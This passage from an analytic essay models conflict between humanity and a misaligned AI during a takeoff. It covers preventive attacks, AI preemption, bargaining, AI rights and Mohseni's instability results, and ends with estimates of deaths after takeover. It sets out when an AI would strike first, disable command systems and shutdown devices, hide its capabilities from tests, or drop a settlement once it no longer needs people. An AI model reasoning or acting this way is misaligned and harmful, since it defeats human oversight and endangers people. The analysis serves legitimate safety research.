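|---|---|
| 10% | about 20 years |
| 20% | about 13 years |
| 30% | about 6.7 years |
| 35% | about 3.4 years |
| 40% | none |

The last row assumes that an AI certain to win a war would still leave people 40 per cent of everything rather than fight, because it would lose that much by fighting. This assumption is doubtful for AI. Goldstein himself expects the stronger side to lose less and less in a conflict as the gap in power grows. If the AI would lose nothing in a war late in the takeoff, people could expect nothing from bargaining with it, and they would have reason to attack even if a war now would destroy 40 per cent of all resources and the takeoff lasted twelve years.

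The incentive to attack first changes again if the AI cares slightly about people and would leave everyone alive and comfortable while taking nearly all the universe's resources. In the model, that outcome is an almost total defeat for humanity, because only shares of resources are measured, but most people would probably prefer it to a war that could kill billions. The appeal of a preventive attack therefore depends heavily on how people expect a victorious AI to treat them.

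In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy gives other reasons why speed might matter. Leaders rarely know how far a rival will rise, so they may treat a fast rise as a sign that the rival will overtake them by a wide margin. A fast rise also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an understanding with the rival, which makes force look like the only option. Levy says only that speed "might also be important".

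His points fit takeoff well, up to a certain speed. If AI advanced noticeably every few months, governments might panic and drop slower alternatives to attacking, such as new safety rules or better computer security. In a slower takeoff, they could strengthen their defences, which would make the eventual shift in power smaller and more gradual. But if AI advanced too quickly for governments to organise an attack, they would have no military option either.

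Powell describes another reason to attack, which does not require a shift in power. A country may be able to deter an enemy indefinitely but find the expense unbearable. In 1953 President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. People might likewise be able to contain a misaligned AI by monitoring every large computer in the world. If an attack had a 90 per cent chance of success and would destroy 5 per cent of their resources, its expected value would be 85.5 per cent of what they have. They would then prefer attacking to any permanent monitoring that used more than 14.5 per cent of their resources. This pressure would arise mainly in a slow takeoff, since in a fast one nobody would have to pay for the monitoring for long.

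### The record of preventive attacks

States have often acted on this kind of reasoning. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the new trans-Siberian railway would let Russia send more forces to East Asia. German leaders in 1914 feared that by 1917 they would no longer be able to win a war against Russia and France together. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

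But states have also let rivals overtake them. Levy's examples include Britain, which did not go to war when the United States became the stronger power at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons. So the motive for preventive war can exist without producing a war, and Levy knows of no case in which it was enough by itself to cause one.

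*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tested statistically how much the motive matters, which a handful of famous cases can't show. Earlier studies had measured how power actually changed, but leaders start preventive wars over changes they expect, and the war itself may stop those changes from happening. The 2015 study therefore used a model to forecast each state's future power. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

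This supports the basic prediction, though only for states. The forecasts are also a stand-in for what leaders believed. AI power would be much harder to forecast, since there is no record of past AI powers to base a forecast on.

Power transition theory, an older school of thought in international relations, predicted that the danger would be greatest when a rising state was about to catch up with the leading one. *Unfair fights*, a study of states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons, found instead that the risk is greatest when a dominant power faces a rival that is still weak but rising. This makes sense if the dominant power can win easily and with near certainty. For AI, it suggests that people would be most likely to attack early in the contested period rather than when the two sides were evenly matched.

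Levy's earlier paper, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), suggests that a declining side with an enormous advantage has less reason to act, because its position isn't under immediate threat. Humanity could easily be in that position with an AI, in which case many people wouldn't yet see a need to attack when attacking would be easiest.

### Recognising the danger

In the bargaining model, both sides know that their interests conflict, but people facing a rising AI would have to work out whether it was an opponent at all. An AI might be growing more powerful because it does what its developers want, in which case attacking it would destroy something valuable without any benefit.

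Suppose that a harmless AI would leave people with everything they have now, and a misaligned one would eventually take it all. Early on, shutting the AI down might have a 99 per cent chance of success and destroy only 1 per cent of resources. People should do so if they think there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned. Later, if an attack has a 90 per cent chance of success and would destroy 20 per cent of resources, they should attack only if they think the chance of misalignment is above 28 per cent. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success and would destroy 40 per cent of resources, the threshold is 70 per cent.

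So people need less evidence to justify an early attack, but they are also likely to have less then. Shutting down a harmless AI by mistake would lose them more if it could have made them much richer. If a harmless AI would double what they have, and they could never build another, even the early shutdown would be worthwhile only if the AI was more likely than not to be misaligned. If they could build a safer AI soon afterwards, they would lose little by shutting down the first.

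People would also have to see the AI's power growing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on rivalry between governments, notes that satellite images show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it or what they can do. An AI facing a possible attack also has reason to make itself look weaker than it is. In war, by contrast, the weaker side often exaggerates its strength to get better terms.

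If people were sure to notice any attempt by an AI to gain power, and could stop it with an attack, the AI would have good reason not to try. If it could act in secret, it might gain an advantage that people could no longer undo. People who know this may attack on suspicion alone, because danger may exist even when they see no sign of it. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by the danger of Iraqi weapons programmes, but inspectors later found no active nuclear programme.

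This means that humans could attack even an AI with no plans for a takeover if it couldn't prove it had none. The more easily humans could win, the less evidence they would need before attacking, so an AI would be most at risk of a mistaken attack while it was weak.

A slow takeoff would give people more time to gather evidence, but also more opportunities for false alarms. If an AI behaved well for years while it waited, people might come to believe it was safe just as their best chance to attack was passing.

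### Agreeing to attack

The model also treats humanity as a single party, but real governments would have to agree to attack. Levy (1987) quotes the historian Alfred Vagts, who thought coalitions could not easily fight preventive wars and that such wars came from a single autocratic power acting alone or dominating its allies. Levy's main exception is a rival whose ideology threatens other powers from within, as revolutionary France's did in 1792. A misaligned AI working inside every major economy might cause similar shared alarm.

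Otherwise, each government would have reason to leave the attack to someone else. A country that switched off its AIs would fall behind any country that didn't. Levy describes the same problem among states, where a power that weakens itself by attacking one rival becomes more vulnerable to the rest. He expects preventive attacks to be less likely when there are several strong powers, partly for this reason and partly because a declining state can look for allies instead.

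Domestic politics could push leaders in either direction. Powell describes a government that gains from war because victory would help it stay in office. Suppose a country can keep 70 per cent of the disputed resources in peace but expects only 56 per cent from war. The ruling party takes nine-tenths of whatever the country has, leaving the rest to the opposition. Its chance of keeping power is 40 per cent in peace and 90 per cent after a victory. The party can expect about 29 per cent of the resources in peace and 46 per cent from war, so it fights even though the country does worse.

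Leaders who expected to lose their jobs to AI might reason the same way. Others might owe their positions to the companies that run the AIs, or rely on AI to win elections, and these leaders would refuse to attack it however dangerous it became. Levy adds that democratic leaders have reason to avoid an unpopular war now and leave a greater danger to their successors.

But one government could attack without the rest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that if one state seemed likely to build superintelligence first, others might attack it rather than trust it to respect their independence later. The essay puts the chance that such a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 per cent. It is about wars between states, but a misaligned AI in one of the targeted data centres could also have good reason to fear people, even if nobody suspected that it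 was misaligned.

An attack might also only delay the threat. Levy notes that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Bombing an AI's data centres would destroy its hardware, but developers elsewhere would still know how to build similar systems, and copies of the AI might survive on other computers. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and the comparison would fit people who wrecked their own power grid to stop an AI that could return.

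### Having time to attack

Governments need time to recognise what is happening and agree on a response, and a fast takeoff may be over before they have done so. The bargaining model implies that they would have had a strong reason to attack throughout the takeoff.

This makes the relation between speed and preventive war different from the one Levy describes for states. As takeoff gets faster, people have more reason for alarm and fewer alternatives to force, but beyond some point they don't have time to use force either. A planned attack by many governments might be most likely at a moderate speed, which would frighten them but still leave them time to act. In a very slow takeoff, they might use the extra time to build better defences, or they might get used to the danger.

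People could attack faster if they had prepared. They might agree on what evidence would justify a shutdown and give someone the authority to order it, so that the decision took hours rather than months. They might also install ways to cut off data centres quickly. These preparations would make people more dangerous to an AI in a fast takeoff and might deter it from attempting a takeover, but they would also give it another reason to disable human defences first.

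Humans might attack in desperation even if they had very little time to act. Levy cites psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks when all their options look like losses, and gives Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example. A government that realised too late what was happening might launch an attack with a 5 per cent chance of success. So an AI couldn't be sure that people would stay peaceful just because the odds were against them.

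### How fear of attack could make the AI strike first

Goldstein points out that a rising power may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. Political scientists call this *preemption*. Levy distinguishes it from prevention, in which a state that isn't about to be attacked starts a war to avoid becoming weaker. People might attack an AI preventively, and the AI might try to preempt them.

Whether it would do so depends on how much its chances would improve if it waited and how much it would lose if people struck first. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it strikes today and a 10 per cent chance if people strike first. If it survives the next year in peace, its chance will rise to 90 per cent. Let $x$ be the probability that people attack within the year. Waiting is better for the AI if

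$0.1x+0.9(1-x)>0.3$

The AI strikes first only if it thinks the chance of a human attack, $x$, is above 75 per cent. If its power is growing more slowly, so that its chance of winning would reach only 40 per cent after a year, it strikes first if $x$ is above about 33 per cent.

A fast-growing AI has a further reason to wait, which is that the wait is short. If the first AI needed only a month to reach a 90 per cent chance of winning, even a 75 per cent yearly risk of attack would amount to only about 11 per cent over that month. It would be foolish to start a war it would probably lose to avoid so small a risk. The danger of preemption is therefore greater in a slow takeoff, where the AI is exposed to attack for longer and gains less from each month of waiting.

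An advantage for whoever strikes first can cause war even if nobody's power is otherwise changing. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a side that decides to keep talking hands its opponent the chance to attack first. If striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by $2f$, patient states go to war when

$2f(1-d)>d$

With 20 per cent of resources at stake, the gap has to exceed 25 percentage points. In the example, the AI's gap is only 20 points, which is not enough by itself, but it could easily be larger in practice. An AI might be able to disable military communications before anyone noticed an attack, while people might have to cut off every copy of the AI at once. Goldstein notes that AIs may also make decisions in nanoseconds, so people might get no warning.

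If people thought the AI was considering an attack, they would have more reason to strike at once, and the AI, expecting that, would have more reason to act first. Levy (1987) says that the preemptive motive is generally stronger than the preventive one, and that having both is particularly destabilising. He also says that a stronger state can sometimes risk letting its enemy strike first, as Israel did in 1973, but that a weaker one rarely can. The AI would be the weaker side early in the contested period.

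The AI might also get more warning of an attack than people would. Governments would have to discuss their plans, often on computers that the AI could read, while the AI could plan without anyone noticing. Twenty governments negotiating a joint shutdown would probably alert it long before they agreed. A small group acting in secret would be more likely to surprise the AI but less likely to reach every copy of it. The AI might even mistake a government's contingency planning for a decision to attack.

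Rising powers can respond to such threats with force, or they can try to look harmless until they are strong enough to be safe. Levy (1987) draws on experiments in which people preferred a nearly certain gain to a gamble, and he suggests that a rising state should likewise avoid risky wars. But an AI may not share human attitudes to risk. In a later article, Levy notes that most historical studies of preventive war neglect what the rising side feared and whether it considered striking first, so we can learn little from history about how often this happens.

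An AI that struck first would gain most from hitting whatever people could use against it, such as command systems, weapons and the controls of its own data centres. This might not require killing many people. But a weak AI might be unable to disable a country's defences without destroying its cities, and an attack that failed to disarm people could start the full-scale war it was meant to prevent.

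## Whether a long contest could end in a settlement

An AI that expected heavy losses in a war might prefer a deal with people to striking first. A slow takeoff would leave more time to agree on terms, and both sides could benefit from the deal for longer. But the AI would keep growing more powerful after it agreed.

### The case for gradual compromise

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AIs with goals of their own to appear well before any AI could take over the world. People could still shut down or modify such an AI, so it would try to gain more freedom by escaping or by persuading people to grant it. Barnett suggests granting these AIs some freedom, such as the right to own property and make contracts.

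His example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a human, theft or violence would be a poor strategy, because people might shut it down, and then it could make no paperclips. If it could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy paperclips.

Barnett admits that killing people would get easier as AIs became stronger, but he thinks it would also become less important. He compares future humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's goals because they have so little influence. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, their opponents might have good reason to fight them. This supports step 4 of the argument. Barnett answers step 3 by arguing that while people are still dangerous, an AI can gain more by trading with them than by attacking them.

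He adds that AIs might protect weaker parties for selfish reasons. People support norms against harming the elderly partly because they expect to be old one day, and an AI that expects newer models to overtake it could reason the same way. A related argument is that rich AIs would want property rights to be secure and would avoid weakening them by robbing people. But AIs could agree to respect one another's property and still take humanity's. Colonial powers often upheld property rights among their own citizens while seizing land from the people they conquered.

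Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that a settlement can be little better than extortion. Both sides may prefer some deal to war, as Fearon showed, but its terms depend on what each could expect from fighting. As the AIs stood to lose less from war and people had less to offer, the terms would get worse for people. Eventually the AIs might offer people a painless death if they didn't resist. Even that would be better for both sides than a war, so a settlement doesn't guarantee that anyone survives.

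Byrnes also doubts that laws would restrain AIs as well as they restrain people. Most humans care about following their society's norms, which makes it fairly easy to find honest police officers and judges. If almost every AI were looking for profitable ways to break the rules, that would include the AIs enforcing them.

Barnett answered that even under extortion, people would probably be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much larger. He thought people could still have a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged he hadn't fully defended this view.

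### Rights and repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the legal proposal that Barnett draws on. They start with a game in which humanity and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack the other. The game's payoffs are numbers that represent how much each side values each outcome.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
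| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and fighting back against an attacker brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer peace, which would give them 3,000 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that today's law would probably trap humans and AIs in one. Unlike the commitment problem, a prisoner's dilemma can arise without any change in the balance of power.

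Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, they point out that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. If AIs had them too, humans and AIs could make many small exchanges, and each side would have future profits to lose by attacking.

As a rough calculation, suppose the AI values each year's benefits 5 per cent less than the previous year's. A lasting peace worth 3,000 is then equivalent to 150 a year, and a victory worth 5,000 to 250 a year. If the profits from trade add more than 100 a year to the value of peace, the AI no longer gains by attacking peaceful people. It would still attack if it expected them to attack, since fighting back is worth 1,000 and staying peaceful is worth nothing. So trade makes peace possible, but each side also has to trust the other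 not to attack.

By the same calculation, the peace would end once robots could do people's work so cheaply that trade was worth less than 100 a year to the AI, because the AI would then do better by attacking. If people saw this coming, they would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument, because such AIs "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking them. Their proposal therefore applies during the contested period but not necessarily afterwards.

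Giving an AI rights might also shorten the period in which humans remain a threat to it. An AI that could own property could buy chips and robots, so the deal that gave it a reason to stay peaceful might help it reach the point where it no longer needed a deal.

### When trade stops protecting people

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines Barnett's undefended claim that people would be better off than before AI. In his model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes each unit more productive in human hands, so people need only a share $x_h$ of the total to be as well off as before. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, a tenfold increase in productivity means people need a tenth of the resources.

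The AI's *independence*, $\theta$, is the fraction of its full productivity that it could keep without human help. At $\theta=0$ it can do nothing alone, and at $\theta=1$ it has no use for people. To get their help, it must leave them at least a share $\bar{x}$, which keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, a deal can make both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

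$\theta < 1-\max(\bar{x},x_h)$

Suppose people need 10 per cent of all resources to be as well off as before, and 5 per cent would keep them working. If an AI has 80 per cent independence, the other 20 per cent of its productivity depends on human help, so it would give up at most 20 per cent of the resources. A deal that gave people 15 per cent would benefit both sides. Once the AI's independence reached 90 per cent, it would give up at most 10 per cent, and no deal could benefit both sides.

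People can also threaten the AI. Mohseni writes $\gamma$ for the cost they could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of everything the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. The AI will then accept a deal that keeps people as well off as before only if

$x_h < 1-\theta+\gamma$

At 95 per cent independence, the AI in the example would give up only 5 per cent of the resources in exchange for human help. If people could also destroy 8 per cent of its potential output, it might give up as much as 13 per cent, which is more than people need, but it would be better off if they didn't exist.

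Needing human workers gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, whereas being threatened by people gives it a reason to make concessions to them but also, for its own security, to look for a way to eliminate them. A settlement that depended mainly on threats would be most fragile late in the contested period, when the AI no longer needed human workers but human weapons could still threaten it.

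Threats also weaken as the AI grows. If people can still do the same damage after the AI's potential output has grown tenfold, $\gamma$ falls from 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The AI's productivity doesn't appear in the first condition, because it raises both what the AI can produce alone and what it can produce with help by the same proportion. Trade therefore fails when the AI becomes independent, however productive it is by then. A slow takeoff would keep people useful for longer only if it also delayed the robots that could replace them.

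Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working, unless they could do better by refusing. In the example, that share is 5 per cent of the resources, which would leave people with about 62 per cent of their former welfare. If several AIs competed for human help, people's share could rise, but never above what the help was worth. Competition between groups of people would lower it, because an AI that could get the same labour or chips from several countries could deal with whichever asked for least. A group that controlled something irreplaceable might do well while everyone else fell below their old standard of living.

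An AI that cared about people might leave them more than they could earn. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight of $\alpha$ in the AI's preferences and the AI's own goal a weight of $1-\alpha$. For people to stay as well off as before alongside a fully independent AI, the weight must be more than

$\dfrac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h+b}$

where $\kappa$ is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources and $b$ is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If people need a tenth of the resources and $\kappa$ is 10, the AI must put at least 61 per cent of its weight on human welfare. If $\kappa$ is 1,000, it must put more than 99 per cent.

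Mohseni cautions that such percentages depend on the units of measurement. The broader claim that the AI must be almost perfectly aligned assumes that it can always make good use of more resources, and that those uses grow faster than people's needs shrink. If people could live well on a billionth of the resources, even a very capable AI might need to care about them only slightly, which fits Redwood Research's view that a little concern could save most people. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far. But that minimum would be a tiny share of the resources of an AI with industry throughout the solar system, so his result is more worrying while the AI and humanity are both confined to Earth.

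### Promises made during the transition

Mohseni also considers a two-period case in which people can halt AI development while they still have leverage. After the first period, people can stop the AI from becoming more capable and independent, which keeps the current deal in place. If they don't, the two sides bargain again after the AI has grown stronger.

Suppose people get 60 units now and the AI gets 40. Further progress would raise the total to 200, but the AI would then leave people only 30, so people would halt development and keep their 60. Both sides would do better if the AI could make a binding promise to give people 70 and keep 130. Mohseni shows that if the AI can commit itself to a future share, people never halt development when continuing could have benefited both sides.

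A binding promise would have to constrain an AI that might later outthink whoever was enforcing it. People would have to bargain for that promise, so they would get better terms by insisting on it early. A slow takeoff would give them longer to design and test the arrangement while they could still refuse to continue.

An AI that cares moderately about people might make a halt more likely, because it might offer such good terms now that people would have more to lose by continuing development. In Mohseni's worked example, people needlessly halt development in most cases when the AI doesn't care about them, and in even more when it cares moderately. The needless halts disappear only when the AI is close to perfectly aligned.

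People must also know when to halt. If they would stop any highly capable AI, then even a well-aligned AI has reason to hide its abilities. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests have a 40 per cent chance of exposing the deception. Hiding is then worth 60 to the AI on average, so it will hide if the disadvantages of doing so are smaller than that. If highly capable AIs are fairly rare and all of them hide, people can't use the tests to tell which AIs are dangerous. This deception wouldn't be evidence of misalignment either. Mohseni therefore advises against making a halt depend on capability alone, and suggests also monitoring how much AI still relies on human labour, chips and power.

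One AI's promise may not bind the AIs that replace it. Suppose trustworthy AIs leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, while selfish AIs keep everything and use it to grow. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 10 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 5 per cent, which is less than the trustworthy AIs give up, so the selfish ones spread. Confiscating 30 per cent would raise the expected penalty to 15 per cent, and the selfish AIs would die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as selfish AIs become more common. In this example, the selfish AIs would take over once they made up more than a third of the population.

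### Being poor and being killed

Mohseni's standard is whether people are as well off as they were before AI. Being worse off by that standard is very different from being dead. People might live on less than they have now, or keep a good income but lose political control.

Mohseni accepts that an AI might be able to get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, which would leave them no worse off even if it neither needed nor cared about them. He thinks this unlikely for an AI whose goals can always use more resources, since it could take people's land and energy, or outbid them for both, without having to fight a war. Horses and mules posed no threat to people, but their number in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

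Barnett and Mohseni could therefore both be right. A dominant AI might have no security motive for killing people and also no reason to keep them fed. People who could no longer afford food would die because of the AI's use of resources, as in Soares's industrial argument. Mohseni's model is strong evidence against relying on trade for a good life after the contest, but it doesn't show that a dominant AI would kill people to make itself safer.

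### An AI that can leave Earth

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) suggests that an AI could escape human control without defeating humanity. It would cooperate at first because it would need Earth's factories and supply chains to build robots and spacecraft. It would then gradually set up its own industry elsewhere, perhaps on Mars, until it no longer needed anything from Earth. People and machines might want different places to live, since machines don't need air or mild temperatures.

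Potapov applies this to Saklakov's model. In its main example, the AI would confront people if this lost it less than 48.75 units. If industry in space reduced the chance of shutdown in each time step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, that limit would fall to about 8. With no risk of shutdown, the AI would gain nothing from a confrontation.

But the AI would also lose less from a confrontation as it came to rely less on Earth. If that loss fell from 60 to 20 while the limit fell from 48.75 to 8, the AI would stay peaceful throughout. If the loss fell to 5 instead, the AI would attack. Potapov's argument is qualitative and doesn't show which would fall faster. He expects the pressure for conflict to weaken, because Earth would no longer restrict what the AI could do.

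Potapov also acknowledges that neither side could easily prove its good intentions. People might see a robot industry on Mars as preparation for an attack they would be unable to stop later, and try to destroy it early. He estimates that the plan could take several decades to a century, though advanced AI might speed it up. In a fast takeoff, the contest on Earth would probably be over long before the AI could leave.

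If a settlement left Earth to people and the rest of the solar system to the AI, the AI would give up little, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. But once the AI controlled everything else, only its own preferences would keep it from taking Earth too.

### When plunder would be a bad investment

Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about an AI that stays. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, he argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI, and the AI is short-sighted.

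Even an AI that doesn't care about people will trade with them if they can punish theft and are willing to bear the losses from doing so. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, it will limit what it takes because people can move their production elsewhere. If they can't leave, a patient AI still has reason to tax them rather than take everything, because people who expect to lose all they make will produce less.

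Suppose the AI could either rob people of everything, which would yield 100 units this year and only 10 a year afterwards, or tax them, which would yield 40 every year. It would prefer the tax if it valued next year's income at more than about two-thirds of this year's. Thompson expects most superintelligences to be patient enough, because a digital system can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But during the contested period, an AI with a 50 per cent chance of being replaced each year would value next year's income at no more than half of this year's, so it would take everything now.

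Thompson thinks people would keep some leverage even over an AI that could take from them only once. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people could produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance for more. A patient enough AI would pay. A less patient one would ignore them, and they would remain poor.

All these protections depend on people producing something the AI wants. If robots on the same land could provide 45 units a year after the AI had robbed and displaced everyone, it would prefer this to 40 in tax, however patient it was. Thompson argues that people could still be useful because the AI would have better uses for its own computing power than simple jobs. That is true only while people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and thinks it would have little reason to steal from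 them. Its industry might still harm them, and he suggests they could perhaps pay it to stop, but by then they might have nothing it wanted.

So Thompson's three conditions are enough to explain the worst outcome only if the AI still needs human labour. If the AI is independent, patience could make things worse, because the AI would have longer to benefit from whatever it seized.

### What could make a settlement last

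A settlement based only on trade and threats would probably not survive the end of the contested period. The AI would need and fear people less, and would have no reason to keep to the agreement. A long contest could still give people many peaceful years, but the danger might be greatest near the end, when they were about to lose their leverage.

If the AI's growth were capped while it still needed people, both sides could keep the same terms indefinitely without fearing a future shift in power. A natural ceiling on AI ability might achieve this without any agreement, but only if it was low enough to keep the AI dependent on people. Otherwise, people would have to enforce the cap on every developer in every country, even though AIs would have an incentive to hide what they can do. The cap would also have to cover robots and factories, because an AI could become independent without becoming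 any smarter.

People could instead try to preserve their leverage as the AI grew. A fixed arsenal would matter less each year, but if each data centre had a shutdown device, the damage people could do would grow as the AI built more data centres. The AI would have strong reason to find a way around such devices, or to build where people couldn't install them. Keeping human workers essential would be safer in one respect, because it would give the AI a reason to protect them. But it would be expensive, and any country that automated fully could overtake those that didn't.

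An AI that valued keeping its word could honour a settlement even after it stopped benefiting from it. Mohseni counts such an internal constraint as a form of alignment, so relying on one wouldn't avoid the alignment problem. The problem might be narrower, though, because developers would need to give the AI only a strong and lasting refusal to break certain promises, not a full understanding of human welfare. An AI whose goals took few resources to satisfy would also be easier to hold to a settlement, since it would gain little by breaking its word.

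Nobody knows how to confirm that an AI has such a commitment, or how to make sure it passes the commitment on to its successors. An AI planning to break its promise would act just like an honest one as long as people could punish it, so decades of good behaviour alone wouldn't settle the question. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to learn to tell the two kinds of AI apart by examining how they work internally.

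## How the length of the contest affects human survival overall

A short contest gives an AI less time in which killing people would protect it. But people might die for other reasons after the contest, and an AI that moves quickly through the range where humans can threaten it might be more likely to win. Either effect could outweigh the benefit.

### Causes of death other than the security motive

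In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI fighting an equal may have to expand its industry as fast as it can, or seize the resources people need to survive. If every AI slowed down by a few days, they would lose almost nothing in the long run, but an AI that is a few days faster than its rivals can end up with a much larger share.

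Suppose two AIs have industries of the same size, and one pauses its growth for a month to keep the Earth liveable. If industry doubles every month, the AI that paused is left with a third of the total instead of half. If industry doubles every year, it keeps almost 49 per cent. An AI that spares people during a race therefore loses far more ground when industry grows quickly.

Takeoff speed affects the danger of wars between AIs in two opposite ways. A slow takeoff makes it more likely that several AIs will be evenly matched, while a fast one makes any race between them more ruthless. The number of rivals probably matters more, because there is no race without rivals. If so, a slow takeoff increases the risk that humans die from AI wars as well as from the security motive, unless the AIs agree to share.

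Industrial expansion could kill people even without a war. *The Problem* warns that heat and waste from an AI's engineering projects could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Preventing this would delay a lone AI by a month or so. Whether it would accept that delay depends on its values and has little to do with the length of the contest.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research describe ways a slight concern for people might not be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to wait even a month. Another might never get around to protecting people, as human organisations rarely do well at tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. An AI might also keep people alive in shelters, or as digital copies, while it boiled the oceans.

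The remaining cause is the AI's preferences about humans. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with a distorted goal involving them. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as death. Such an AI would be no less dangerous to humans if it won quickly.

These causes may be harder to separate than they look. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would mount a desperate resistance. An AI that began expanding without a security motive could then acquire one if it had misjudged how completely it had won.

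### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people now living will die, on average across the possible outcomes. He gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction, which he defines as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. The table below gives his estimates for each cause.

| Cause of death | Share of people killed | Chance of extinction | What the estimate assumes |
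|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% in expectation | 15% | AI takes over |
| AI actively wants to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | AI takes over |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts on the way | About 25% in expectation | 5% | AI takes over, and industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction |
| All causes | About 50% in expectation | About 25% | AI takes over |

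The figure for industrial expansion depends mainly on whether the AI cares about people at all. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that it has at least a small motivation to keep them alive, whether from its own preferences or because others would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance that a small motivation would fail to save them at about 20 per cent, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motivation exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival slightly, because some AIs might care a lot and others might not want to expand quickly.

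The shares killed can't simply be added, because nobody dies twice. If the three causes are independent, and an active wish to kill accounts for about 6 per cent of people on average, the share who survive is

$0.70\times0.94\times0.75\approx0.49$

which matches Greenblatt's total. If the AI took over without killing anyone, the last factor would become 1, and the share killed would fall from about 51 per cent to 34 per cent. So on his numbers, even a bloodless takeover would leave two-thirds of the expected deaths. A contest so destructive that the takeover itself killed half of humanity would raise the total to about 67 per cent.

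The security motive matters much less if AIs are likely to be indifferent to people. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care about people even slightly. On this view, developers who could make an AI care about humans for their own sake would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. If industrial expansion killed 87 per cent of people, the way the AI fought the contest would hardly change the total death toll, which would be about 91 per cent with Greenblatt's estimate for the takeover itself and 88 per cent without it.

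Levin's estimates are more extreme than Greenblatt's. He gives a 29 per cent chance that humanity dies out or survives only as a tiny group in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

He thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He also compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because the passengers are all in the same crash, while eight billion people live in very different places. Plagues and wars have often killed a large part of a population and spared the rest.

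Part of the gap between 89 and 50 per cent may come from how Levin and Greenblatt define a takeover. Levin's figure fits a calculation using only his first two groups. If the middle group loses half of humanity on average, expected deaths are 29 plus 4 points out of 37, or 89 per cent. This calculation leaves out takeovers in which fewer than 1 per cent of people died, whereas Greenblatt includes bloodless ones. If 10 of Levin's other 63 points were bloodless takeovers, his figure would fall to about 70 per cent.

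All these numbers are judgements, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People who have thought about the subject for years change their minds. One commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, then added that mass death now seemed notably less likely. Greenblatt doubts that such disagreements should affect what people do, because a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived it.

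### Total deaths

To compare takeoff speeds, it is also necessary to know how likely a takeover is and how many people die if none succeeds. Let $T$ be the chance of a takeover, $k$ the share of people killed if it succeeds, and $f$ the share killed by failed attempts if it doesn't. The expected share of people killed is

$D=Tk+(1-T)f$

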